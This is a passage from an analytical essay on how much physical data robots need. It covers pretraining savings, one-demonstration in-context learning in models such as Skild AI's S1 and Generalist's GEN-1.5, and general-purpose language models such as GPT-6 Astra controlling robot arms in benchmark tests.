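Critics also doubt that the graphics card would be enough, because it may be too small to hold enough parameters and might take years or decades to train an adult-level mind. They think the methods most likely to save data do so by using more computing power, as EfficientZero does when it plans and the groups of language models do when they average their predictions.

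Byrnes objects to calling such methods sample-efficient when comparing them with people. He says AlphaZero's 40 million games would still be an important fact about it even if all but a hundred had been simulated internally. The objection is fair if the question is whether machines learn as brains do. It matters much less to a robotics company, because simulated attempts use electricity, whereas real ones wear out robots, take up operators' time and break cups.

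## How pretraining changes the data a new task needs

Many robotics companies already use pretraining to reduce the data each new task takes, without waiting for a brain-like algorithm. Pretraining itself takes a lot of physical data, so how much it helps depends on how much data it saves on each later task and how many of those tasks there are.

### What goes into the prior

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. Four billion of them started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. A second network of 860 million parameters uses the larger network's internal activity to produce the next 50 movement commands, enough for one second on most of the company's robots.

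The company trained this model on recordings from many kinds of robot, first-person video of people, and questions about web images. It also kept clumsy and failed attempts, which engineers usually throw away. Labels give each attempt's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, the engineers ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, models trained with these labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while models trained without them sometimes got worse.

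Different data can train different parts of a model. *UniWAM* (2026) combines about 5,000 hours of robot recordings, 5,000 hours of first-person human video and 8.3 million questions and answers about images and video. The questions and answers train only the part that handles language. Human video also trains a part that predicts future images. Only robot data trains the part that produces movements, because the team considered hand positions estimated from video too imprecise.

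Other groups do use those hand positions. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each human hand as a gripper. It describes the hand with three numbers for position, four for orientation, and one for how far it is open, based on the distance between thumb and index finger. A two-armed robot can use the same 16 numbers, eight for each arm.

To test whether learning hand movements matters, researchers pretrained models on the same 1,000 hours of video and then fine-tuned them on a simulated robot. With unfamiliar backgrounds, a model that had only learned to predict video succeeded 13% of the time, while one that had also learned to predict hand movements for half of the video succeeded 35%. Video of many kitchens and workshops was therefore much less useful without a record of how people moved in them.

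Ordinary video doesn't record force, but for *FACT* (2026), people handled objects while wearing gloves that measured it. Removing the force readings from pretraining hurt performance most on contact-sensitive tasks. This supports Brooks's view that video leaves out something important, but it also suggests that companies can collect some of what is missing without a robot.

### How much task data pretraining saves

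In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from public robot datasets and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. They fine-tuned it on individual tasks and compared it with networks of the same design trained from scratch on each task. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing. Each policy made 50 attempts at a real task and usually 200 at a simulated one, from matched starting positions.

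On five complicated simulated tasks absent from pretraining, the pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the networks trained from scratch. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, the pretrained model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a network trained from scratch did with all of them.

Even the better policies often failed at these tasks. The network trained from scratch never finished setting the breakfast table, so the researchers compared how many steps each policy completed. The threefold saving in data is therefore for getting partway through a task, and it may not hold for reaching 99% reliability.

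More pretraining also helped when task data was scarce. The researchers pretrained on a quarter of their own tasks, then half, then all, and then all plus the public datasets. With 15% of the demonstrations for each new task, results improved at every step.

Pretraining on human video also reduces the need for demonstrations. Ma and colleagues compared models pretrained on 0, 500 and 5,000 hours of human video, fine-tuning each on 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations per task for 50 simulated two-armed tasks. The 5,000-hour model did better with 25 demonstrations per task than the 500-hour model did with 50. With unfamiliar backgrounds, it succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 37.9%. When the lighting, clutter and table height also changed, the success rates were 21.8% and 16.2%.

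The saving was larger when the comparison was with training on no human video. With unfamiliar backgrounds, five demonstrations per task after 5,000 hours of pretraining gave better results than 50 per task without pretraining.

The researchers also used a real robot to test a model trained on 50,000 hours of human video. It learned four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, from 50 demonstrations of each. In the setting where people had recorded the demonstrations, it succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model without the human video. After the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting, it succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with 1 of 40 for the model without the video.

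Human video can be more useful than the same amount of robot data. In simulation, models pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video did better than models pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. People work faster than teleoperated robots and in more places, so an hour of human video may contain more variety. Ma and colleagues found that success rose faster with added hours when those hours included new tasks and scenes.

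The saving also appears in surgical robotics, but pretraining only saves task data if it teaches something the task requires. In *FlowScope* (2026), a surgical robot had to pick up an object. After pretraining on how points in a scene move in three dimensions, it succeeded in 52% of attempts with half the demonstrations, about as often as a policy trained from scratch on all of them. After pretraining on the instruments' movements instead, it succeeded in 26% of attempts with half the demonstrations, slightly below the 28% for a policy trained from scratch on the same half.

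### The one-hour result

Generalist's GEN-1 was pretrained on about half a million hours of data and learns a new task from about one hour of robot data. The pretraining data came from devices worn by people, so the model has to learn both the task and a new body from that hour.

Success rates averaged 19% from scratch, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1, but tasks differed widely. Generalist reports 2%, 50% and 99% for servicing robot vacuum cleaners, and 42%, 62% and 99% for packing phones. Pretraining helped far more with the vacuum cleaners, perhaps because a network without pretraining can learn more of the phone task from an hour of examples.

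The rise to 99% came from better methods as well as pretraining. The networks trained from scratch used GEN-0's design, while GEN-1 added better algorithms, practice with feedback and human guidance during training. The rise from 19% to 64% therefore best isolates the effect of pretraining. In some tests GEN-1 also matched GEN-0 using a tenth of the task data, which again reflects both more pretraining and better methods.

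Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% reliability, and that some jobs need even higher reliability or speed. The results are still strong evidence that recordings of people can prepare a model for an unfamiliar robot, but they don't show that an hour is enough for every task.

### Tasks and robots the model has never seen

Sometimes a pretrained model needs no new data to do a task on a new robot. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry data on small, light, two-armed robots, and none on a pair of much larger industrial arms. On its first attempts with the large arms, the company's π0.7 model folded shirts 80% of the time. Ten human operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded on 80.6% of their first attempts.

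On the large arms, the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited their reach better than the movements in its training data, where people operating small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. A second model helped by generating pictures of what the next stage should look like on the new robot.

This is one of the best results for the view that smarter learners need far less physical data, because the model needed no additional data for an unfamiliar combination of task and robot. But its pretraining already included shirt folding, and both robots had simple two-fingered grippers. The model had to combine things it knew separately, without having to learn how cloth behaves or how to control five fingers.

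It is also hard to tell which tasks are new to such a large collection. Physical Intelligence had no robot recordings of loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appeared in its human videos and in outside datasets. π0.7 could put a sweet potato in the air fryer when a person gave it spoken instructions for each step. The company then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses each step, after which the robot could do the job without help. This required no new recordings of movements. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that related skills may be elsewhere in the data under other labels. Success rates were usually 60–80% on unseen tasks or combinations, and often above 90% on familiar ones.

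The breadth of the data also seems to matter. When the researchers removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, performance on short unseen tasks fell much more than when they removed a random 20%.

Data from one robot can also compensate for a shortage on another. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested models trained on 300 to 30,000 hours of data. One robot had less than two hours of data for each of six groups of skills. It failed completely at five of those groups with the model trained on the least data, but had at least some success at them with the model trained on the most. Occasional success is still far from a usable skill.

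### When pretraining adds little

With enough task data, the advantage of pretraining can disappear. Ma and colleagues trained an improved version of their model on 50 demonstrations per task. In the same simulated scenes as the demonstrations, it succeeded 87.9% of the time without pretraining on video of people at work, and between 87.4% and 89.0% of the time with 100 to 50,000 hours of it. All versions, including the one without this pretraining, used a network that could already generate video.

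The same models differed greatly in unfamiliar scenes. With new backgrounds, the success rate rose from 29.2% without human video to 73.2% with 50,000 hours of it. The demonstrations already covered what the robot needed in familiar scenes but included nothing about the new ones.

Barreiros and colleagues saw a similar pattern on 16 simulated tasks that their pretraining had included. They compared a pretrained and fine-tuned model with a network trained from scratch. Under normal conditions, the pretrained model was clearly better on three tasks and clearly worse on one. When they changed the conditions, it was clearly better on ten. They conclude that a model with less pretraining may be good enough when task data is plentiful.

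Pretraining can save a large share of the task data in one study and very little in another, even when it replaces the same number of demonstrations. Suppose it replaces 100 (an invented figure). With ten demonstrations, the pretrained robot performs like one trained from scratch on 110, so it needs one-eleventh as much task data. With 1,000 demonstrations, it performs like one trained on 1,100, a saving of only 9%. Similarly, in the friction example, experience with similar cups replaced about six tests, however many the robot needed.

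Pretraining helps more when the task differs from the demonstrations, because additional demonstrations in the same room don't replace experience of other rooms. It also helps more when a task has many steps, since a network trained from scratch may never recover from an early mistake. Pretraining may help little with a robot for one fixed workstation where someone can record a thousand demonstrations, but it would probably help a household robot much more.

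Better use of the task data can also reduce the need for a prior. *FACTR 2* (2026) used 250 demonstrations of each of five precise tasks, such as fitting belts around pulleys. Its policies processed images with a pretrained network, but the part that produced movements started from random weights. On the belt task, a basic policy completed 15% of the steps. Adding an estimate of the forces on the arm as an input raised this to 43%. Training five times as often on the moments just before contact raised it further to 77%, with the same 250 demonstrations.

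That comparison shows that the basic policy missed most of what it could have learned from the demonstrations. This gives some support to the idea that a better learner would need less data, although here people, not the policy, worked out which moments mattered. None of the policies had learned from other robots' data, so the experiment doesn't show whether pretraining would have helped further.

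Adding pretraining data can make a robot worse. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a robot's average success on three tasks was 55% without human video. With hand movements as the training signal, it rose to 75% after 3,000 hours of video, then fell back to 55% after 5,000. Success on a task with a cup went from 100% to 40%. With 20 attempts per task, some of this may be chance. But with a different method of extracting movements from the same video, the average kept rising, to 85% at 5,000 hours. This suggests that the method of processing video can matter as much as the amount collected.

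### Who pays for the prior

A sceptic can object that pretraining merely hides the cost of learning a task. In the earlier example, where GEN-1's rival needed 200 hours per task, the answer depended on the number of tasks. Suppose the rival needs only 50 hours per task to do equally well (also an invented figure). Dividing GEN-1's pretraining equally among the tasks gives:

| Number of tasks | Pretraining per task | With one hour of task data | From scratch |
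|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 hours | 50,001 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 501 hours | 50 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 hours | 6 hours | 50 hours |

Pretraining uses a thousand times as much data as starting from scratch for ten tasks, but only about an eighth as much for 100,000 tasks. The two use the same amount at about 10,200 tasks, when the 49 hours saved on each task add up to the half a million hours of pretraining data.

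The objection therefore holds for a company with one production line, but probably not for a whole economy. It also rests on the assumption that all hours of data cost the same. If an hour of robot data costs ten times as much as an hour from someone wearing sensors, half a million sensor hours cost as much as 50,000 robot hours, and the break-even point falls to about 1,020 tasks.

Increasing the human video used for pretraining from 500 to 5,000 hours let Ma and colleagues halve the demonstrations for 50 tasks, from 2,500 to 1,250. The resulting model also performed better than the one trained on less video and twice as many demonstrations. If each demonstration took ten to thirty seconds, as Holson estimates for real robots, the reduction amounts to only about three to ten hours of robot time. The extra video was still worth using because it already existed in public collections and the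 resulting model can be the starting point for thousands of other tasks. Filming another 4,500 hours of people at work would not have been worthwhile for these 50 tasks alone.

A laboratory that downloads a pretrained model needs less data of its own from the first task, because someone else has already collected the pretraining data. Society as a whole saves data once enough tasks share the same pretraining. If the pretraining data contains the supposedly new task, or if each new kind of robot hand requires another half a million hours of data, the data collection has merely moved to the pretraining stage. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding result suggests that a new arm doesn't require that much data, but it provides little evidence about a new hand.

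These savings show that a learner with the right experience needs much less data for its next task, which supports only part of the thesis. In every study, the larger savings came with more physical data or better ways of using it, so the results don't show that greater intelligence could replace that experience.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Companies may also lack the physical data to build prior knowledge as broad as a language model's. In an August 2025 article in Science Robotics, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that robotics faces a "100,000-year data gap".

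The 100,000-year figure is an estimate of how long a person would take to read a language model's training text. A large model might train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to finish. GEN-1's half a million hours amount to 57 years, so 100,000 years is roughly 1,750 times as much.

Goldberg doubts that the usual shortcuts will close the gap. Teleoperation produces only one hour of data for each hour a person works. Video is plentiful, but exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from it, as the falling scores in *LAPT-Scale* illustrate. Video also doesn't show forces, which the gloves in *FACT* are an attempt to capture.

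One reply is that reading time is a poor unit for comparing text with movement. A two-armed robot that records 14 joint and gripper positions 50 times a second produces about 2.5 million numbers an hour, while a person reads about 14,000 words in that time. Most of those numbers barely differ from the ones before, so the robot doesn't learn 175 times as much. But nobody knows how many hours of movement teach as much as an hour of reading, so the gap could be much smaller or larger than Goldberg's. Robots can also learn from more than movement, since models such as π0.7 build on what a language model has already learned about objects and instructions.

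Robots may also need far less than 877 million hours to be useful. In the tests with new backgrounds, success rose from 49.1% with 100 hours of human video to 73.2% with 50,000, or about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, success would reach 100% at around 50 million hours. The trend can't continue exactly, because success rates flatten as they approach 100%. The tests also used short tasks in simulation. Still, this estimate gives no reason to assume robots need as much data as a language model's training text.

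Paying people to record their work may be enough to close even the full gap. A hundred thousand people who each recorded 2,000 working hours a year would close it in about four and a half years. At $20 an hour (an invented wage), that would cost about $17.5 billion. A few very large companies could afford this, though it would surprise anyone who expected intelligence to make the data unnecessary. The recordings would also have to cover different activities, because a million hours of people packing the same box would add little.

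Goldberg prefers to have robots do paid work while they collect data. Engineers would use conventional methods, such as geometry, physics and hand-written control programs, to make robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots would then record their own work, as Waymo's cars do and as do the parcel-sorting machines at Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. The data would be almost free, but it would cover only jobs that robots could already do.

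At the 2025 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Atlanta, leading researchers debated whether data would solve robotics. The case for data is that nobody can write equations or rules for every shirt, cable and cluttered drawer, while networks trained on examples already handle many of them. Code has the advantage that engineers can inspect a program, explain why it failed and sometimes prove that it will stay within safe limits. They can also write an arm's geometry into the program, so it doesn't have to be learned from thousands of examples.

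*FACTR 2* combines known physics with a small amount of robot data to estimate contact force. The robot measures how hard its motors are working and subtracts the effort needed to move the arm through empty air, which leaves the force of contact. The subtraction is ordinary physics and doesn't have to be learned. But equations alone predict the effort poorly because they leave out friction and slack in the particular arm, so the researchers trained a small network on ten minutes of the arm moving freely. On an arm with built-in sensors to check against, the network's average error was 0.55 newton-metres, compared with 1.47 for the better of two methods based on equations. Using known physics reduced the data needed to ten minutes, but that data had to come from the robot itself, and another arm may need its own.

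## Learning a task from one demonstration in context

In 2026 several groups reported robots that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, using in-context learning instead of fine-tuning. The only additional data for a new task can then be one video, sometimes a few seconds long. This looks like the efficiency the thesis predicts, but most of these models had already trained on huge amounts of physical data.

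### How a network learns to use an example

Suppose many of a robot's training recordings begin with a cup and a sponge on a table. In half, the robot lifts the cup, and in the other half it wipes the table. Engineers pair each recording with a demonstration of the same task, perhaps filmed in another room. They then train a network to predict the robot's movements from the demonstration and the current camera image, with no other indication of which task to do.

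A network that ignores the demonstration can only guess between the cup and the sponge, so it is often wrong. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors, which makes the network rely more on the demonstration. A network trained on two tasks could memorise a response to each, but one trained on thousands does better by learning something general, such as how to find the matching objects in its own scene and bring about the same change. It can then apply what it has learned to a demonstration of a new task without any change to its weights.

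Each training scene has to allow more than one task. If every table with a sponge led to wiping, the network could infer the task from the sponge and would never need the demonstration. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024), which describes an earlier robot model of this kind, reports that it helps to train on several tasks that start from the same scene.

Unlike fine-tuning, a demonstration in the input affects a network only while it remains there. In-context learning can also be hard to distinguish from recognising a familiar task. A network that learned to open jars during pretraining might use a demonstration only to identify the task. To an observer, it would seem to have learned to open jars from one example.

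A demonstration can also be ambiguous because the same actions may fit different goals, as Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICLR*. Someone who slides a cup to the left might want it next to the plate or only be making room for a bowl. Their method adds visual reasoning to the demonstrations to make the intention clearer.

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, blurred the line between the two methods. Most of their model's weights stay fixed while the robot works, but small networks inside it have "fast weights", W, which change at every moment *t*:

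W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇L

L measures how badly a small network predicts one summary of the current moment from another. ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest, and η is the step size. Repeated updates compress what the robot has seen and done into the fast weights. These weights return to their starting values before each new attempt, so updating them is more like storing a memory than fine-tuning.

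### Skild AI's S1

*Introducing S1*, published in August 2026 by the robotics company Skild AI, describes a model trained to follow video demonstrations. Its longest tasks take up to ten minutes and include potting a plant, cooking pancakes and making pour-over coffee. For the plant task, staff recorded a person giving the only demonstration from 9:16 to 9:22 one evening and had the robot working by 9:27.

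To measure the benefit, the company trained pairs of models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. Both models in a pair had the same data, the same computing power and almost the same design, but one received the task as a video and the other as a language instruction. On tasks absent from training, the video-prompted model trained on 100,000 hours succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 9% for the language-prompted model.

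With only 1,000 hours of data, the video-prompted model trailed the language-prompted model on familiar tasks, 43% to 53%, and it overtook that model only with more data. Skild AI suggests that a model with few examples can fit too closely to the details of the videos, while an instruction has fewer details that could mislead it. The ability to learn from one demonstration therefore took a lot of physical data to develop.

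The company also fine-tuned the language-prompted model on up to 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of a new task. By interpolating between measured points, the company estimated that this model needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66% that the video-prompted model reached with one video. If each demonstration took, say, five minutes, 380 would take about 32 hours. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned model reached 86%. The company did not fine-tune the video-prompted model, so nobody knows how many it would need to reach 86%.

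Part of the gap between 66% and 9% may come from missing information rather than worse learning. A short instruction to pot a plant doesn't give the order of the steps or show where to dig. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 could load an air fryer when a person talked it through each step, and similar coaching might have helped the language-prompted model here. Skild AI agrees that language is often too coarse to describe a new sequence of steps, and adds that words are a poor guide to a movement the robot has never made, such as flipping a pancake.

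The video-prompted model also coped better when the scene differed from its training data. In the hardest of five conditions, the robot had to make half of its movements with the opposite arm, and the language-prompted model lost up to three times as much of its success rate as the video-prompted model. When the scene differed from the demonstration, the video-prompted model could handle moved or replaced objects. It got much worse only when it had to switch arms, which suggests that it depends heavily on the plan in the video.

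### Finishing a ten-minute task

The 66% is the robot's average success rate on the individual steps of a task, with people correcting any failure so that it could attempt the next step. Skild AI gives no success rate for whole tasks completed without help.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*^*n*. The company says the long tasks have dozens of steps. With 24 steps and *p* at 0.66, the robot would finish about once in 21,000 attempts. At 0.86, the rate after 2,000 demonstrations, it would finish about once in 37. To finish half the time, it would need a success rate of about 97% on each step.

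The real completion rate is probably much higher, because S1 often tries again after a mistake and because success rates may vary widely between tasks. Suppose the robot succeeds at 98% of the steps in half the tasks and 34% in the other half. The average is still 66%, but the robot would finish tasks in the easier half about 62% of the time. A robot with the published average could therefore already be useful for some jobs and hopeless at others.

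In *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, Wessling (2026) quotes Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, as saying that S1 is "not quite" ready for people's homes. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, and that people cannot keep correcting them on every new task. If so, a robot can start from one demonstration but will need its own practice before it can work unsupervised.

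### An ability nobody trained for

Generalist tested GEN-1.5, also announced in August 2026, on ten much shorter tasks, such as opening zips and taking money out of a wallet. It averaged a 59% success rate with one demonstration in its input (standard deviation 10 percentage points) and 83% after ten rounds of weight adjustment (standard deviation 9 points). Each of these tasks is closer to a single step of an S1 task than to a whole one, such as potting a plant, so the two companies' success rates are hard to compare.

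One round of fine-tuning on one minute of data gave 66.5% success on one task. In some cases, the model did better with a demonstration in its input than after one to five rounds of fine-tuning on the same data. Skills learned in context are more brittle than fine-tuned ones, but the robot can sometimes recover from its mistakes.

Generalist trained GEN-1.5 to predict what people did next in continuous recordings from homes, warehouses and factories, not to follow demonstrations. The recordings never cut from a demonstration to a separate attempt, and they included no simulated data. Even so, a real robot running the model could follow a demonstration that the company had recorded entirely in a simulator.

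The roboticist Chris Paxton says in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) that robot models, unlike language models, don't seem to develop this ability naturally, and that developers often have to train for it. One of Generalist's hypotheses for the exception is that physical work is repetitive. When someone packs forty boxes, the best guide to the next movement is often how the person packed the previous box. A model that predicts such recordings well may learn to look back at an earlier example and repeat it, much as if engineers had supplied demonstrations. Generalist says the cause is difficult to pinpoint.

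Paxton thinks this year's results from Generalist, Skild AI and two other groups show conclusively that in-context learning can scale to general handling tasks. He compares this to the arrival of GPT models because people with no training in robotics could show a robot what they want. He favors demonstrations mainly because they specify a task more precisely than words do. For example, "put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes. That is a good reason to expect robots to become easier to use, but a robot that understands a task can still fail to carry it out, for instance by dropping the milk.

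### Learning from falls

The context can also consist of the robot's own experience. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a walking policy in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy received no description of the robot's body and had to infer it from how the joints responded. During training, it made several attempts in a row and kept its memory after a fall. The reward covered all the attempts together, so the policy could earn more reward by using an early fall to walk better later.

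The researchers then simulated ten existing robots that the training had not included. On a scale where 1 means reaching a randomly placed goal, the policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A policy that received exact information about the robot's body but could remember only a short stretch of movement averaged 0.78, so a few seconds of experience can be more useful than an exact description of the body.

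The policy also adapted to damage on real robots. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, but within two or three seconds it had shifted its weight and could walk on three legs. After they cut off another robot's lower legs, it took seven or eight seconds to find a way to walk on what was left. An especially unstable two-legged robot fell on the policy's first attempt and walked steadily on the third.

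This is strong evidence for the argument's fourth premise, that a learner with a good prior has little left to measure, at least for walking. A damaged leg changes many things about a robot, but the learner could detect enough of them from a few seconds of movement. Walking tolerates small errors fairly well, though. A foot can often land a centimetre from the ideal spot, but a key that far off won't go into a lock. Training the prior also took 500 times as much computing power as training a policy for one robot, and the researchers had to design the range of possible bodies by hand.

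Jiang and colleagues applied a similar idea to handling objects. They recorded 100 attempts at assembling a toy car, in which a person took over whenever the robot made a mistake. The usual method, training only on the corrections, improved the scores of two models with long memories by an average of 13%. The researchers also tried including the mistakes as context, while still training the models to imitate only the corrections. This raised the average gain to 33% with the same recordings. When the trained robot missed a screw, it could raise its arm and try again until it succeeded.

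### Intelligence or breadth of experience

The thesis is that intelligence lowers the need for physical data, but none of these experiments varied a model's general ability while keeping its physical data the same. In Skild AI's comparison, the gains on unseen tasks came with more physical data. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, during which the number of weight adjustments it needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens and then to one. The company also improved the model's design and algorithms during that period, so more data cannot explain the whole drop.

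These models learned to learn quickly after a great deal of experience. Skild AI's comparison used 100,000 hours of data, which is more time than a 16-year-old has spent awake and was only a filtered part of the company's data. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, so by that definition learning from one video is less impressive than it looks. As with GEN-1, the amount of pretraining matters less as more tasks share it. The Rundown AI notes that Skild AI has not yet measured the savings in deployment.

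Better methods also contributed. With the same 100,000 hours of data, giving the task as a video instead of an instruction raised success on unseen tasks from 9% to 66%. The toy car recordings also became more useful when the researchers kept the mistakes. A capable AI researcher might find many more such improvements, as Forethought expects, but some may help only with a large dataset, as video prompting did at Skild AI.

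Human insight can also make single demonstrations more useful. Paxton describes how Edward Johns and colleagues taught a robot a thousand tasks in one day with one demonstration of each, partly by dividing tasks into smaller parts. Even if they worked around the clock, they spent less than a minute and a half per task on average. A more intelligent system might work out for itself how to divide a task.

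A direct test of the thesis would compare models with equal physical data but different general ability, and count how many demonstrations each needed. *ScaleVLA* came close to such a test with fine-tuning. Another approach is to give demonstrations to general-purpose models not built specifically for robots, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Learning a skill or selecting one

In the circuit task in *RoboTTT*, a demonstration selects and combines skills the robot already has. The circuit's parts can go together in 80 ways. Jiang and colleagues trained the robot on 20 of them, then showed it a video of a person assembling one of the other 60. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which arrangement to build.

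The robot succeeded in six of ten attempts. A version with a simpler memory failed all ten because it picked up the wrong parts or put them together in the wrong order. In a separate test, where the instruction described the arrangement in words, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. The video therefore conveyed roughly what a sentence would. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 80 arrangements, which is far less information than a robot needs to grip a small part and snap it into place. The robot had learned those skills from pretraining and six hours of robot data for the task.

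Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, similarly argues that a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds cannot teach a robot running GEN-1.5 to grasp and control objects from scratch, so it can only show the robot what to do now. Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Ten rounds of adjustment changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that the adjustments mostly rearranged existing knowledge. That is plausible but not conclusive, because a small change in weights can sometimes change a network's behaviour a lot.

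Combining old skills can still produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. The company put two separate demonstrations into the model's input, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did one after the other and made connecting movements that appeared in neither demonstration. After fine-tuning on five minutes of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it could use a banana instead of the brush. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

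Skild AI's pancake flip is the best candidate for a new skill learned from a demonstration. Pathak told Wessling that staff had searched "millions of hours" of data for flipping of any kind and found none. In Pathak's view, the robot could flip the pancake because it had seen how the spatula moved. It had presumably already learned to hold tools and guide them along a path, but this path was new, so the robot needed the video for more than choosing a skill it already had. The video would not have shown how hard to press the spatula under the pancake, so the robot had to get that from earlier experience or discover it by touch.

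A task can also seem newer than it is if no one searches the training data carefully. Generalist searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes for the closest match to the dustpan trick and found little resemblance. But this kind of search can miss a similar movement with a different name, such as lifting soil with a trowel. Skild AI criticises the tests of GEN-1.5 and RoboTTT for using mostly short tasks or ones already covered by training. A milder version of this criticism applies to S1, because its training may have included most of a task's movements even if it didn't include the task itself.

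A stricter experiment would remove a whole type of contact from pretraining. For example, engineers could delete every recording that involves a screw thread, then show the robot one jar being opened. If the robot could then open jars and bottles of various sizes, it would have learned something about threads from the demonstration and its own attempts. Neither Skild AI nor Generalist reports a test like this, which would be expensive because it requires pretraining a second model. Even ordinary comparisons are slow. In December, Paxton (2026) quoted Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", since a clear result takes a long time once models perform fairly well.

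LocoFormer's three-legged walk partly resembles this experiment. The training included no three-legged robots, and the policy learned to walk from its own experience, without a demonstration. But it had been trained on a huge variety of other bodies, so it may have adapted a familiar gait rather than developed a new one.

People also do much of their work by selecting and combining skills. The students who wiped up wine with the two-armed robot already knew how to wipe a table, and needed only to see the task and get used to the controls. If most jobs consist of familiar movements in new combinations, a robot that can select well will need little additional data for most of them. A job that depends on an unfamiliar kind of contact could still require a lot of data.

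## General-purpose models controlling robots directly

The argument's third premise is that gains in general ability, which come mostly from digital data, carry over to physical learning. General-purpose models, which are multimodal language models built for broad use, such as writing software or answering questions about pictures, allow a fairly direct test of this premise. AI companies release stronger ones every few months. Researchers can connect several of them to the same robot, leave their weights fixed, and see whether the more capable models control it better or learn from fewer attempts.

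### How a language model moves an arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that soon after the release, an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. After five rounds, it had produced a remarkably good painting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran a much larger test on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. On each turn, the model receives three camera images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist, along with the positions of the grippers. It replies with a target position, tilt and opening width for a gripper. Ordinary software with no learned components works out the joint movements and carries them out. The model then receives new images and a note of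 how far the gripper ended up from the target. It has up to 100 turns per attempt.

The model has no command such as "pick up the cup", and it is not given distances. It has to judge from flat pictures that a handle is, for example, 12 cm to the left and 3 cm lower. In the main test it attempted every task zero-shot, with no demonstrations or practice.

### Astra against 40 robot policies

Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, 50 at each task. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.88% with the same software. Zhang and colleagues also compared Astra with the published results of 40 policies trained on robot data, and Astra ranked above all of them.

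The robot policies had a large advantage in marginal data. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, explain that RoboDojo offers 100 demonstrations of each task for training, except for the tasks it calls "open", which have none. The success rates, in per cent, show how much this matters:

| Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best-ranked robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, such as stacking bowls | 0.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |
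| Precision, such as inserting tubes | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Long tasks, such as tidying a table | 0.0 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Memory, such as repeating a sorting order | 1.7 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Open, such as following varied instructions | 2.8 | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra leads overall because of the open tasks. On the other four kinds, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. That is still a striking result for the optimists, because Astra had no demonstrations and came within about three points of the best-ranked policy, which had 100 per task. But both policies fail about four times out of five, which is too often to be of much use.

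General ability seems to help most on tasks the demonstrations don't cover. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested language models as supervisors of a trained robot policy, where they could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. Every language model tested made the policy worse on familiar tasks. On three new tasks that the policy could not do alone, however, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a significant share.

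On precision tasks, Astra scored 4%, compared with 16.75% for DM0.5 and 20.42% for the best policy in that category. Its results varied even more between individual tasks. Astra arranged numbered pieces into the largest possible number 60% of the time, while no robot policy did so more than 4.7% of the time. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. In a tile game, Astra could pick out the matching tile from its own collection, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task, while the best policy succeeded in 90%. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

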